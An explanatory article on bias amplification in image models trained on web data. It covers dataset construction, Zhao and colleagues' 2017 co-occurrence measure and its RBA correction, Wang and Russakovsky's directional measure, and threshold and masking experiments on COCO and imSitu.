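# Bias amplification in image models trained on web data, and how it is detected

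## What bias amplification is

Image models learn from photographs and the words people have attached to them. Collections of these photographs contain correlations between groups of people and what they are doing, such as more women than men in pictures of cooking and more men than women in pictures of engineers. Bias amplification occurs when a trained model makes such a correlation stronger than it was in the training data, rather than just reproducing it. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) point out in *Directional Bias Amplification* that the dataset alone cannot explain this effect, because the learning algorithm contributes to it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced the term to computer vision in *Men Also Like Shopping*, where they measured the effect in labelled photographs.

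Every measurement of bias amplification needs a protected attribute and a task label. The protected attribute is the group membership under study, such as perceived gender or perceived race. The task label is what the model has to recognise or depict, such as an activity, object or occupation. Bias here means a correlation between the two, and amplification means that this correlation is stronger in the model's outputs than in a baseline, normally the training data.

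### Images and captions from the web

Labelling images by hand produces clean data but limits how much there is. MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, holds about 330,000 examples, according to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). Image generators need far more, and their builders take it from web pages. The LAION-5B dataset has 5.85 billion pairs of images and text. Its makers started from Common Crawl, a public archive whose roughly monthly snapshots each cover about 3 billion pages. Their software searched the page code for images with alt-text, downloaded them, and dropped any with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. A model called CLIP then scored how well each text matched its image, and the makers discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28. This filtering step removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs. The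 smaller dataset that preceded it, *LAION-400M* (2021), came from much the same procedure.

Alt-text is the text a web page supplies for an image in case the image cannot appear. Screen readers read it aloud to blind visitors, and search engines use it to index the page. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) note in *Who's in and who's out?* that many site owners write it mainly for search engines. Many others write none. When WebAIM (2025), a web accessibility group, checked the home pages of a million popular sites, 18.5% of the images had no alt-text. Of the images that had it, 13.4% had something like "image", a file name or a repetition of nearby text. Even good alt-text can be oddly selective. One news caption reproduced in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives a worker's nationality, the hotel whose debris the worker is clearing, the date and the town, but not the worker's gender, which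 a model can only learn from the pixels.

The CLIP filter also changes who is in the data. Hong and colleagues audited it on a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs and found that it removed higher proportions of material associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men. Some groups that were already scarce in the raw pool lost proportionally more. The share of women in the training data therefore depends on the stage at which it is measured. Newer collections add a recaptioning stage. *MONET* (2026) cuts 2.9 billion raw pairs to 103.8 million and uses vision-language models to write new captions for them.

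### What the models do

A classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, and a captioner returns a sentence. The user normally sees only the highest-scoring answer for each picture.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, places pictures and texts in a common numerical space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Given a batch of N matching pairs, training pulls the N true pairs close together and pushes the N² − N false pairings apart. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, and the training set held 400 million from the web. CLIP can then classify pictures without further training. Given the names of the candidate labels as text, it picks the one nearest to the picture. CLIP was also used to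 filter LAION-5B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion uses it to encode prompts. Researchers use CLIP to label the gender of the people in Stable Diffusion's images.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture is left. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes three components. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a large network that has learned to approximate the distribution of its training images removes the noise from a compressed version of the image, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a researcher can run one prompt, such as "a photo of an engineer", several hundred times and count who appears.

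### Preserving, weakening and amplifying

Suppose that 70 of every 100 training images of some activity show women. A model preserves this correlation if 70% of its outputs for that activity show women, weakens it if 60% do, and amplifies it if 85% do. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) use a score that is zero in the first case, negative in the second and positive in the third.

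For image generators, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure each share's distance from an even split:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Here G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. If T is 70, a generator whose images are 85% women scores 35 − 20 = 15 points of amplification, and one whose images are 60% women scores 10 − 20 = −10. A generator whose images were 30% women would score zero, even though it had reversed the correlation. Seshadri and colleagues leave such reversals out of their analysis.

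### Why a good fit need not keep the proportions

A classifier can fit its data well without reproducing the data's proportions. A small example shows why.

A classifier might have to predict the gender of the person in each of 100 new pictures of the same activity, where 70% of the people are women, with no visual clues because everyone is facing away from the camera in heavy clothes. If it predicts "woman" every time, it is right 70% of the time. If it instead predicts "woman" at random in 70% of cases and "man" in 30%, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Training that rewards accuracy therefore favours always predicting "woman", which raises the share of women from 70% in the pictures to 100% in the predictions.

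Real pictures usually carry partial information about which class they belong to. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, analysed this situation for an idealised case in which the features of each class follow bell curves. The best possible classifier then over-predicts the more common class by an amount that depends only on how common that class is and how far apart the two classes lie, measured in units of their spread. If the more common class makes up 70% of the data, their formula gives it a predicted share of about 96% at a separation of 0.5 (where the two groups look nearly alike), 83% at a separation of 1, and 73% at a separation of 2. With a 50/50 split, the effect disappears.

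In this idealised case, the classifier is already the most accurate one available, so any correction lowers accuracy. Amplification does not require a badly designed model or mislabelled data. Leino and colleagues found the same pattern in real tabular datasets that roughly fit their assumptions. In records of drug use, where the classes overlap heavily and the more common one makes up 78%, the classifier over-predicted it by 12 percentage points. In breast cancer records, where the classes are better separated and the majority is 63%, it over-predicted the majority by 2 points.

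Generators are different because they don't have to give a single best answer. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) notes that diffusion models learn to fit the data distribution, so one would expect them to replicate its biases. If 70% of the training images showed women, a perfect sampler would draw women 70% of the time. Actual generators often don't match the data this way. *Position* (2026) lists this gap as an open problem: setting the share of women in a given profession to a chosen rate in the training data does not make a generator show women at that rate, and no known training method does.

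### Three baselines

Studies compare a model's outputs with its training data, with real-world statistics such as official workforce figures, or with an even split between groups. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to amplify bias.

A hypothetical generator shows women in 80% of its pictures of an occupation. Women appear in 70% of its training images of that occupation and hold 85% of the actual jobs. The generator amplifies the correlation between women and the occupation by 10 points relative to the training data, but weakens it by 5 points relative to the workforce. It differs from an even split by 30 points, though "amplification" is a loose term for that difference because an even split contains no correlation to strengthen.

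Comparing a model's output with its training data isolates what the model has added. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, observe that this comparison also avoids any prior view of what a fair share would be. The other two baselines, the workforce and an even split, depend on such a view. A generator that matches the workforce is realistic, while one that matches an even split treats the groups alike, and people can reasonably want either. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) separates the question of what share is ideal from the question of what the model changes. It defines bias as distance from an ideal share, then studies how that distance shifts between training and generation.

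Changing the baseline can reverse the result for a real model. Wang and Russakovsky measured how strongly occupations influenced whether FitBERT, a language model that fills blanks in sentences, chose "he" or "she". The model's outputs scored 0.137 against an even split of the two pronouns, which is amplification. The same outputs scored 0.037 against Wikipedia, part of the model's training text, and −0.125 against 2016 US labour figures.

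Outsiders usually can't see the training data of commercial image generators, which leaves the other two baselines. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared the output of 13 generators with US labour statistics. In stereotypically male jobs, men made up 93.0% of the images and 81.1% of the workforce. In stereotypically female jobs, they made up 22.5% of the images and 17.0% of the workforce, so the generators weakened that stereotype. In jobs without a strong stereotype, the figures were 68.3% and 49.8%. Contreras, who works for a maker of evaluation software, concludes that the generators amplify occupational stereotypes, but the figures fit an excess of men in every category better than an exaggeration of both male and female stereotypes.

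### Perceived gender and its limits

Nearly all of these counts rest on appearance. People in web photographs have seldom said how they identify, and Dehdashtian and colleagues describe most demographic labels in vision datasets as proxies based on what annotators perceived. A generated picture does not show a real person, so the figure in it has a gender presentation but no gender identity. Researchers still need labels to tell whether a model treats groups differently. Wang and Russakovsky would ideally have people disclose these labels themselves, and they warn against building systems that predict gender where no application needs it.

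Most studies use two gender categories. Zhao and colleagues did so to simplify their analysis. Seshadri and colleagues exclude non-binary people because, they argue, inferring a non-binary gender from appearance would risk misrepresenting them. A binary label can also be wrong for a transgender person. Studies usually divide race into a few discrete groups.

The labelling procedure also limits what these studies measure. Seshadri and colleagues kept a training or generated image only if CLIP assigned one gender a probability of at least 0.9. This avoids many doubtful labels, but it also excludes people whose appearance doesn't clearly fit either category. Contreras had a language model judge whether each image showed a man. A human rater agreed on 135 of 140 images, and most disagreements involved ambiguous cases such as hidden faces. This is good evidence that the model and the rater judged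 appearance similarly, but it isn't evidence of anyone's gender identity.

### Bias without amplification

An amplification score of zero does not make a model's predictions unbiased, as Hall and colleagues state explicitly. The model still reproduces the correlation in its training data. In the extreme case, where every training image of an activity shows a woman, a model that always shows women doing that activity scores zero because the correlation cannot get any stronger.

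The measure uses the dataset as the correct baseline. This is reasonable when the labels record a plain fact, such as whether a photograph contains an oven, and a classifier that made no mistakes would amplify nothing. It is harder to defend for an instruction like "draw an engineer", where no gender is correct. An average can also hide amplification in individual occupations. FitBERT showed no overall amplification relative to the labour figures, but it favoured "he" in general, which strengthened the correlation for some occupations and weakened it for others by roughly the same amount.

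A model can show little bias amplification and still have very different error rates for different groups. Wang and Russakovsky found the clearest case outside image recognition, in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its predictions showed almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off for "high risk". But at all realistic cut-offs, the two racial groups they compared had very different rates of false alarms, meaning people marked as high risk who did not reoffend.

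## Activities and objects in labelled photographs, 2017

In the autumn of 2016, Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, noticed that image-recognition software he was building tended to associate pictures of kitchens with women. He told Wired, in an article excerpted in GenderAvenger's *Machines Taught By Photos Learn a Sexist View of Women*, that he had wondered whether he and other researchers were unknowingly putting biases into their software. He and four colleagues tested two widely used photo collections. Zhao and colleagues presented the result in September 2017 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, where their paper won the best long paper award.

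### The photographs and their labels

The first collection, imSitu, covers activities. *Situation Recognition* (Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi, 2016) introduced it to describe a picture as a verb plus a set of roles, such as the agent, who performs the activity. A picture of sheep-shearing gets the verb "clipping", the agent "man", the tool "shears" and the place "field". imSitu has 504 verbs and 126,102 images, with 200 to 400 images per verb.

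The images came from Google Image Search. Yatskar and his co-authors searched for common phrases containing each verb, then paid crowd workers to remove pictures that did not show the activity. On average, only 6.6% of the search results were usable. Three workers then filled in the roles for each remaining picture, choosing the most specific term that fitted from WordNet, a dictionary database. That instruction makes workers more likely to choose "man" or "woman" than "person". The gender ratio for a verb in imSitu therefore depends on what the search engine returned for certain phrases, and it may not closely match how often men and women actually do the activity.

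The second collection is MS-COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues described in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). They collected its photographs from Flickr, where amateurs upload their pictures. They searched for pairs of objects such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone mostly returns pictures in which the dog is large and centred. Crowd workers then marked which objects each picture contained.

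COCO's object labels don't distinguish men from women, so Zhao and colleagues took gender from the captions. Each picture has five captions, which Chen, Fang and colleagues collected from crowd workers (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015). They told the workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without proper names, and gave no instruction about gender. Zhao and colleagues labelled a picture "man" or "woman" if any of its captions contained that word, and dropped the picture if its captions mentioned both. If all five writers called someone "a person" or "a skier", the picture has no gender label and isn't counted.

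The researchers also removed verbs that mostly describe animals, such as "wagging", and objects that rarely appeared with people. This left 212 verbs with about 60,000 images, and 66 objects with about 25,000.

### How the model chooses an answer

For both tasks the team used a conditional random field, a model that scores whole descriptions of a picture and returns the one with the highest total. A neural network first turns the picture into a list of numbers, *f*. For an imSitu picture the total is then a sum of parts:

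score = s(cooking) + s(cooking, agent = woman) + s(cooking, tool = spatula) + …

Each part *x* has its own learned weights *w* and its own learned constant *b*:

s(x) = w_x · f + b_x

The model scores "woman as the agent of cooking" separately from "woman as the agent of driving". Each score includes a constant, which can raise the score of a common pair whatever the picture shows. This helps when the person is small or turned away. The constant can make the model more likely to label a cook as a woman, in the same way that it helps the model guess that an object in a kitchen is a spatula.

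Learning each pairing separately also leaves the model with few examples of each. imSitu's training portion has about 150 pictures per verb, and men do the cooking in a third of the cooking pictures, so the model has roughly 50 pictures of men cooking to learn from. Yatskar, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *Commonly Uncommon*, found that this kind of model was less accurate when a picture contained a pairing of role and noun that was rare in training. The COCO model has the same form, with one score for the person's gender and one for each pairing of a gender with an object.

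### The bias score and the cooking example

The measure that Zhao and colleagues introduced is a co-occurrence measure: it counts how often a group and a label appear together. For a label *o* and a group *g*, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ_g′ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of pictures with both, and the sum runs over all the groups. With two genders the score is simply a share. Women are the agents in 66% of the cooking pictures in the training data, so b(cooking, woman) = 0.66. When the trained model labelled pictures it had not seen before, women were the agents in 84% of those it called cooking. The amplification for cooking is 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18.

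The paper's most quoted figures, 33% and 68%, are the gaps between women's and men's shares in the same counts: 66 − 33 = 33 points in training and 84 − 16 = 68 points in the predictions. (The rounded training shares add up to 99.) Because every point women gain is a point men lose, the gap grows about twice as fast as women's share. The abstract describes cooking as "over 33% more likely to involve females than males", which is easy to misread because the 33% is a difference in percentage points. Women were twice as likely as men to be the cook in the training data and more than five times as likely in the predictions.

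To get one number for a whole collection, Zhao and colleagues average over all labels. Writing b* for the score in training and b̃ for the score in the predictions, the mean amplification is

(1/|O|) Σ_g Σ_{o : b*(o,g) > 1/|G|} [ b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g) ]

Here |O| is the number of labels and |G| the number of groups. The condition under the second sum keeps only the pairs in which the group has more than an even share. With two genders each verb therefore counts once, for whichever gender is in the majority. A follow-up from some of the same researchers, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, has a shorter form for a single verb, using only the share of men:

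A = sgn(b* − 0.5) × (b̃ − b*)

The sign is positive if men were the majority in training and negative if women were. Applied to cooking and two other verbs for which the 2017 paper gives figures, it comes out like this:

| Verb | Men in training | Men in predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooking | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| serving | 0.402 | 0.122 | 0.280 |
| tuning | 0.878 | 1.000 | 0.122 |

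"Serving" was slightly biased towards women in the training data and strongly biased towards them in the predictions. "Tuning" was associated mostly with men in the training data and only with men in the predictions.

### Results for 212 activities and 66 objects

These verbs are extreme cases. The mean amplification was 0.050, or five percentage points, across all 212 verbs and 0.036 across the 66 COCO objects.

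In the imSitu training data, 64.6% of verbs appeared more often with men, and nearly half of all verbs appeared with one gender at least 70% of the time. In COCO, 86.6% of objects appeared more often with men. Amplification was larger for labels that were more skewed in the training data. Labels with a bias score above 0.7 had a mean amplification of 0.072 for verbs and 0.081 for objects. Knives, forks and spoons appeared more often with women in the training data and even more often in the predictions. Keyboards and computer mice shifted towards men in the predictions by more than ten points each.

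Individual verbs varied widely around the averages. Only 97 of the 212 verbs (45.75%) showed any amplification, but 154 ended up more than 0.05 away from their training ratio. If both counts are right, at least 57 verbs moved by more than 0.05 in the opposite direction, towards balance or past it.

Some of the measured amplification is due to chance. The set on which the team measured it has about 50 pictures per verb. If women make up 66% of cooks overall, their share in a random 50 pictures will differ from that by more than five points more than 40% of the time, even with perfect labels. A five-point shift in one verb therefore means little, although the 28-point shift for "serving" is hard to explain by chance. Chance errors occur in both directions and mostly cancel over 212 verbs, so the average is better evidence of amplification than most individual verbs. The measure also has a more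 basic ambiguity, which later critics discussed. The share of women among pictures labelled "cooking" rises if the model mistakes a man for a woman, but also if it mistakes a woman's other activity for cooking.

Jia and colleagues examined how much of the amplification comes from making the model give a single answer, which always favours the likelier gender. On imSitu, they compared the top answers with the underlying probabilities. Mean amplification was 0.097 in the top answers, higher than in the 2017 study, and 0.032 in the probabilities. Single answers therefore account for much of the amplification, but the probabilities had already drifted from the training ratio. Jia and colleagues suspected overfitting, since the probabilities became more extreme as the model learned its training pictures too closely. They left a proper test of this to future work.

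### Correcting the predictions

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction, which they called RBA, for Reducing Bias Amplification. It leaves the trained model alone and changes which answers it gives. For every verb, the share of men among the predicted agents has to stay within 0.05 of the share in training:

b* − 0.05 ≤ M / (M + W) ≤ b* + 0.05

M and W are the numbers of men and women the model predicts for that verb over the whole test set. For cooking, the training data has 34% men, so between 29% and 39% of the people predicted must be men.

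No single picture can meet or break such a limit, so the program has to settle the answers for thousands of pictures together. Solving that exactly is very expensive. Zhao and colleagues used an approximation called Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces each hard limit with a price for exceeding it. The price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Every price starts at zero, and the model labels all the test pictures as usual.
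2. The program counts the men and women for each verb. Where a ratio is outside its limits, the program raises the price by 0.1 times the excess. Where there is room to spare, it lowers the price, though never below zero.
3. The model labels every picture again, with the prices now included in the scores.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps until all the ratios are within their limits, or until it has made 100 passes.

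Suppose the first pass labels 100 pictures as cooking, 84 with women and 16 with men. The lower limit of 29% men means that 0.29W − 0.71M ≤ 0, where W and M are the numbers of cooking pictures labelled with women and men. The left side is 0.29 × 84 − 0.71 × 16 = 13, which breaks the limit, so the penalty rises to 0.1 × 13 = 1.3. On the next pass, "woman cooking" loses 1.3 × 0.29 = 0.38 points in every picture, and "man cooking" gains 1.3 × 0.71 = 0.92. Because scores are logarithms of probabilities, this combined shift of 1.3 points changes "woman" to "man" in any cooking picture where the model had rated "woman" up to about 3.7 times as likely. The pictures where the model was least sure change first. The shift can also make the model relabel a picture of a man as cooking when it had chosen a different verb.

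In each pass, this method handles the pictures one at a time, using the model's ordinary procedure for finding the best answer. Developers can add the method to an existing model of this kind without retraining.

| Pictures | Mean amplification | Labels outside the margin | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, development set | 0.050 → 0.024 | 154 → 107 | 24.07 → 23.97 |
| Activities, test set | 0.042 → 0.025 | 149 → 102 | 24.14 → 24.01 |
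| Objects, development set | 0.032 → 0.022 | 40 → 24 | 45.27 → 45.19 |
| Objects, test set | 0.040 → 0.021 | 38 → 16 | 45.40 → 45.38 |

The published reductions of 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects are the ones on the test sets. On the development set, the pictures the team used for its analysis, the reduction for objects was 31.3%. (The starting value there is 0.032, a little below the 0.036 that the paper gives elsewhere for the same set.)

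The correction lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. For activities, accuracy is the share of roles for which the model got both the verb and the noun right. A picture has three or four roles on average and only the agent carries gender, so the correction could mislabel quite a few people without changing accuracy much. Zhao and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the gender labels separately.

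The correction also left 102 of the 212 verbs outside the margin on the test set after 100 passes. Cooking was one of the verbs still outside the margin on the development set, where its share of men rose from 16% to 20% but needed to reach 29%. The method did worst on verbs with little bias in the training data. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to the method making the same adjustment for every picture, which cannot undo a bias that the model has learned from how the images look.

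Jia and colleagues later applied the same kind of limits to the probabilities. Their method looks for probabilities that satisfy every limit and stay as close as possible to the model's own. It reduced amplification in the probabilities from 0.032 to −0.005 and the number of verbs outside the margin from 109 to 5. Amplification in the top answers fell by only 30.9%, to 0.067, because the model still had to pick one answer per picture.

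The loss in accuracy was no longer small with a newer classifier. When Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) applied the 2017 correction to one in *Men Also Do Laundry*, average precision fell from 67.1% to 54.7% on imSitu and from 53.4% to 50.7% on COCO, where the co-occurrence score rose.

### What the correction assumes

The correction needs a large batch of pictures, because a gender ratio is meaningless for a single photograph. Zhao and colleagues used their whole test set each time. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, point out that the compute-heavy optimisation has to run over all the test pictures before the user gets any results. This works for sorting an archive but not for an app that labels photos as people take them. The label on one person's picture can also depend on whose pictures are in the same batch.

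The program also assumes that the new pictures resemble the training pictures. It doesn't use the true labels of the test set, so it uses the training ratio as an estimate of the right ratio. This is reasonable for two random portions of imSitu, apart from chance variation in small samples, but it can do harm elsewhere. If someone ran the correction on 100 photographs from a cooking class for men, and the model had correctly labelled all 100, the upper limit of 39% men would cause the program to relabel about 61 of them as women or to give them some other activity.

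Zhao and colleagues set out to remove the imbalance the model had added and left the imbalance in the photographs as it was. Even if they fully succeeded, the model would still predict about two women for every man in images of cooking, and about seven men for every woman in images of "tuning".

The mathematics allows other targets, though. Wang and colleagues set the target to an even split in a test that did not involve gender. They used pictures of ten kinds of object, making five kinds 95% colour and the other five 95% greyscale. The classifier learned to use colour as a clue to the object, and they tested it on equal numbers of colour and greyscale pictures. The 2017 correction reached 88.6% accuracy, against 88.5% for an ordinary classifier. A simpler adjustment, which divides the model's probability for each pairing of object and colour by how common that pairing was in training, reached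 90.3%. That adjustment works on one picture at a time, but it still requires someone to decide beforehand what the proportions should be.

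## The COCO result re-examined: direction and thresholds

Zhao and colleagues released their model's COCO predictions, which let Wang and Russakovsky check the result in 2021 without training a new model. Wang and Russakovsky objected that the 2017 co-occurrence measure does not account for how common each group is in the dataset as a whole, counts only groups with more than an even share of a label, and mixes mistakes about the person with mistakes about the object. They also found that changing one setting of the model removed nearly all of its measured amplification.

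### Base rates

With two groups, the 2017 measure associates a label with whichever has more than 50% of it, even if one group is much larger than the other. Wang and Russakovsky give an example with 120 people where this picks out the wrong group:

| | Without the label | With the label | Share with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| Group 2 | 10 | 20 | 67% |

People in group 2 are twice as likely to have the label, but the 2017 measure associates it with group 1, because group 1 is three times as large and supplies 30 of the 50 people who have it. If a model exaggerates the real pattern by giving the label to everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1, group 1's share of the label falls from 60% to zero, and the score is 0/30 − 30/50 = −0.6. A negative score would normally mean that the model had weakened the correlation, but here the model has made the correlation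 as strong as possible.

COCO has this kind of imbalance, with about 2.5 men for every woman. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the 2017 measure associates ovens with men. But if ovens were unrelated to gender, a man and an oven would appear together in 1.29% of all pictures. They appear together in only 1.03%, so ovens are associated with women. The trained model strengthened this association. Among the pictures in which it predicted an oven, the share with men was ten points lower than in training, which the 2017 measure scored as −0.10.

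The same problem affects the finding that 86.6% of COCO objects appear more often with men. About 71% of the people in the collection are men, so most objects will appear more often with men. Zhao and colleagues reported that the average share of men for those objects was 65%, which is below this base rate. Only 37.9% of objects had a share of at least 70%, so a comparison with the base rate would associate roughly that many with men.

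### Groups with less than an even share

A model can also exaggerate a correlation by making a rare pairing rarer, and the 2017 measure has no term for this. Wang and Russakovsky give an example with three groups, in which 40 of 50 people in group 1 have the label, 10 of 50 in group 2, and 20 of 30 in group 3. Only group 1 has more than a third of the 70 labels, so the measure counts only group 1. If a model labels group 1 correctly but gives the label to nobody in group 2 and everyone in group 3, it has exaggerated the differences between the groups. Its score is still zero, because group 1 has 40 of the 70 labels, as before.

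With only groups 1 and 2, exaggerating the existing correlation does affect the score, but the size of the effect depends on which mistakes the model makes, even when two models each make ten mistakes in the direction of that correlation. A model that wrongly removes the label from the 10 people in group 2 scores 40/40 − 40/50 = 0.2. A model that wrongly adds it to the 10 people in group 1 who lack it scores 50/60 − 40/50 = 0.033.

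### Mistakes about the person and mistakes about the object

The 2017 measure can't separate wrong gender labels from wrong object labels, because it uses only the model's own labels for the test pictures. Keyboards were one of the 2017 paper's examples of amplification. Men made up 70% of the people pictured with them in training and 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky used the true labels to find out why. The model predicted a keyboard in 0.20% of pictures of men, while the true figure was 0.32%, so it predicted too few keyboards. Among pictures that contained a keyboard, it labelled 78% of the people as men, while the true figure was 70%. Most of the shift therefore came from wrong gender labels, and improving the object detector would have done little to reduce it.

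### The directional measure

Wang and Russakovsky proposed a directional measure that gives two scores. The attribute-to-task score measures amplification in which a person's group influences the predicted label. The task-to-attribute score measures amplification in which the label influences the predicted group. Both use the same formula:

score = (1 / (|A| × |T|)) × Σ_a Σ_t [ y_at Δ_at + (1 − y_at)(−Δ_at) ]

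A is the set of groups, T is the set of task labels, and |A| and |T| are the numbers of each. The sum runs over every pairing of a group *a* with a label *t*. For each pairing, y_at gives the direction of the correlation in the training data:

y_at = 1 if P(a, t) > P(a) × P(t), and 0 otherwise

P(a) is the share of pictures that show group *a*, P(t) is the share with label *t*, and P(a, t) is the share with both. Comparing P(a, t) with P(a)P(t) accounts for base rates. When y_at is 0, the pairing is no more common than chance, and the formula reverses the sign of Δ_at. Such a pairing therefore adds to the score if it becomes rarer.

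Δ_at is the difference between the predictions and the true labels. It has a separate definition for each direction:

attribute to task: Δ_at = P(t̂ | a) − P(t | a)

task to attribute: Δ_at = P(â | t) − P(a | t)

P(t | a) is the share of group *a*'s pictures that have label *t*, and P(a | t) is the share of label *t*'s pictures that show group *a*. A hat marks a prediction, so P(t̂ | a) is the share of group *a*'s pictures to which the model gives label *t*. When one side of the pairing is predicted, the other is the true label, so only mistakes about the predicted side can change the result. Wang and Russakovsky take y_at from the training data and everything else from the test set. The test pictures therefore need true labels, which the 2017 measure doesn't require.

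They illustrate the measure with 80 pictures of people, in which 30 of the 40 women and 10 of the 40 men are painting. Suppose a model predicts "painting" for 90% of the women instead of the true 75%, and is right about every man. For women, Δ = 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, and y = 1 because women and painting appear together more often than they would by chance. For men, Δ = 0. There are two groups and one label, so the attribute-to-task score is (0.15 + 0) / 2 = 0.075.

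A model could also make the opposite mistake, recognising painting perfectly but labelling six of the ten male painters as women. It then calls 90% of painters women instead of 75%. Women's share of the painters rises by 0.15 and men's falls by 0.15. Each change contributes 0.15 to the task-to-attribute score, which is their average, 0.15. This is twice the score in the previous example, although six people are mislabelled in both. Wang and Russakovsky therefore advise against comparing scores between the two directions, or between datasets.

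On the earlier examples, with the gender or other group always predicted correctly, the two measures give these results:

| Model's behaviour | 2017 measure | Attribute to task |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the pattern in the 120-person example to its extreme | −0.600 | 0.333 |
| Exaggerates the differences in groups 2 and 3 of three | 0.000 | 0.178 |
| Removes ten labels from group 2 of two | 0.200 | 0.100 |
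| Adds ten labels to group 1 of two | 0.033 | 0.100 |

The base-rate comparison still depends on what counts as unbiased. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, describe a firm that hires 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants. The directional measure shows no correlation because the firm hired a quarter of each group. A measure based on equal numbers of men and women would show one. They consider the directional measure more suitable for hiring, but for a collection of indoor and outdoor photographs they would prefer equal numbers of all four combinations.

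Separate scores also help in choosing a remedy. Equalizer, a 2018 captioning model, was designed to improve the gendered words in captions. Wang and Russakovsky found that it reduced task-to-attribute amplification but increased attribute-to-task amplification for some objects. For example, an ordinary model captioned one picture as a man standing in water with a baby elephant. Equalizer correctly used "woman" but added a bikini that wasn't in the picture. Using "person" in every caption would remove the task-to-attribute problem and leave developers with only the biased objects to fix. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* has since extended the directional approach to whole captions.

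### Hiding the people

To check that the two scores really capture different things, Wang and Russakovsky hid the people in COCO pictures. They trained a network to predict gender and the 66 objects under three conditions: with the original pictures, with a noisy mask over each person, and with a full mask. Hiding the person should give the model less chance to let gender influence the objects it predicts. It should also force the model to guess gender from the surroundings. The results are averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

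| Measure | Original | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 |
| Attribute to task | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 |
| Task to attribute | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

The 2017 measure rises as people are masked out of the images. Anyone relying on it might abandon masking, even though masking reduced the influence of gender on object recognition. The two directional scores move in opposite directions, as expected. The intervals for the noisy and full masks overlap, so the evidence that masking has an effect is stronger than the evidence that a full mask has a larger effect than a noisy one.

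The averages hide large differences between objects. With the person fully masked, the task-to-attribute score for keyboards rose from 1.6 to 31.2 percentage points. For spoons it fell from −2.9 to −15.3, so the model's guesses moved further against the correlation in the training data.

A mask also doesn't remove every clue about the person. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) found that a network could predict gender better than chance from a person's outline alone. Even a simple classifier given only the average colour of each COCO picture could do so.

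Tokas and colleagues repeated the masking test with another type of network and 12 COCO objects, adding a condition that blacked out the whole rectangle around the person. They estimated that the share of the network's gender prediction that depended on pixels outside the person rose from 38% to 52% as the masking increased. The directional task-to-attribute score rose at every step, from −0.023 to 0.060, while the 2017 measure stayed close to zero until the last condition and then reached only 0.015. On a subset with equal numbers of men and women for each object, the network still relied more on the surroundings as the masking increased, but both measures stayed at exactly zero.

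### The effect of the threshold

The mean amplification in the 2017 COCO test was 0.040. Wang and Russakovsky noticed that the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, although 71.2% were men. A gender classifier gives each picture a score and labels it "man" if the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Wang and Russakovsky chose a new threshold so that the model would predict men as often as men appeared in the data.

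The developer chooses the threshold using a validation set, which is kept apart from the training and test pictures. If the training data has 71.2% men and the validation set has 1,000 pictures, the developer sets the threshold just below the 712th-highest score for "man", so that 712 pictures get that label. The developer then applies the same threshold to the test pictures.

The new threshold reduced mean amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while the much more elaborate 2017 correction reduced it only to 0.021. Once the developer has set the threshold, it also works on one picture at a time, without the large batches that the 2017 correction needs.

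A rough calculation shows why the threshold matters. If the model's excess of 4.4 percentage points of men were the same for every object, the 2017 measure would count it as amplification for the 86.6% of objects it associates with men, and as a reduction for the other 13.4%. The average amplification would be (0.866 − 0.134) × 0.044 = 0.032, or four-fifths of the measured 0.040. The 2017 correction would not remove such an excess, because it lets the share of men for each object differ from training by up to five points.

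The original COCO average is therefore mostly evidence that the model labelled too many people as men, regardless of the objects around them. It is much weaker evidence that the model exaggerated associations between particular objects and men or women. The excess of men was still an error that would have affected anyone who used the model with its default threshold.

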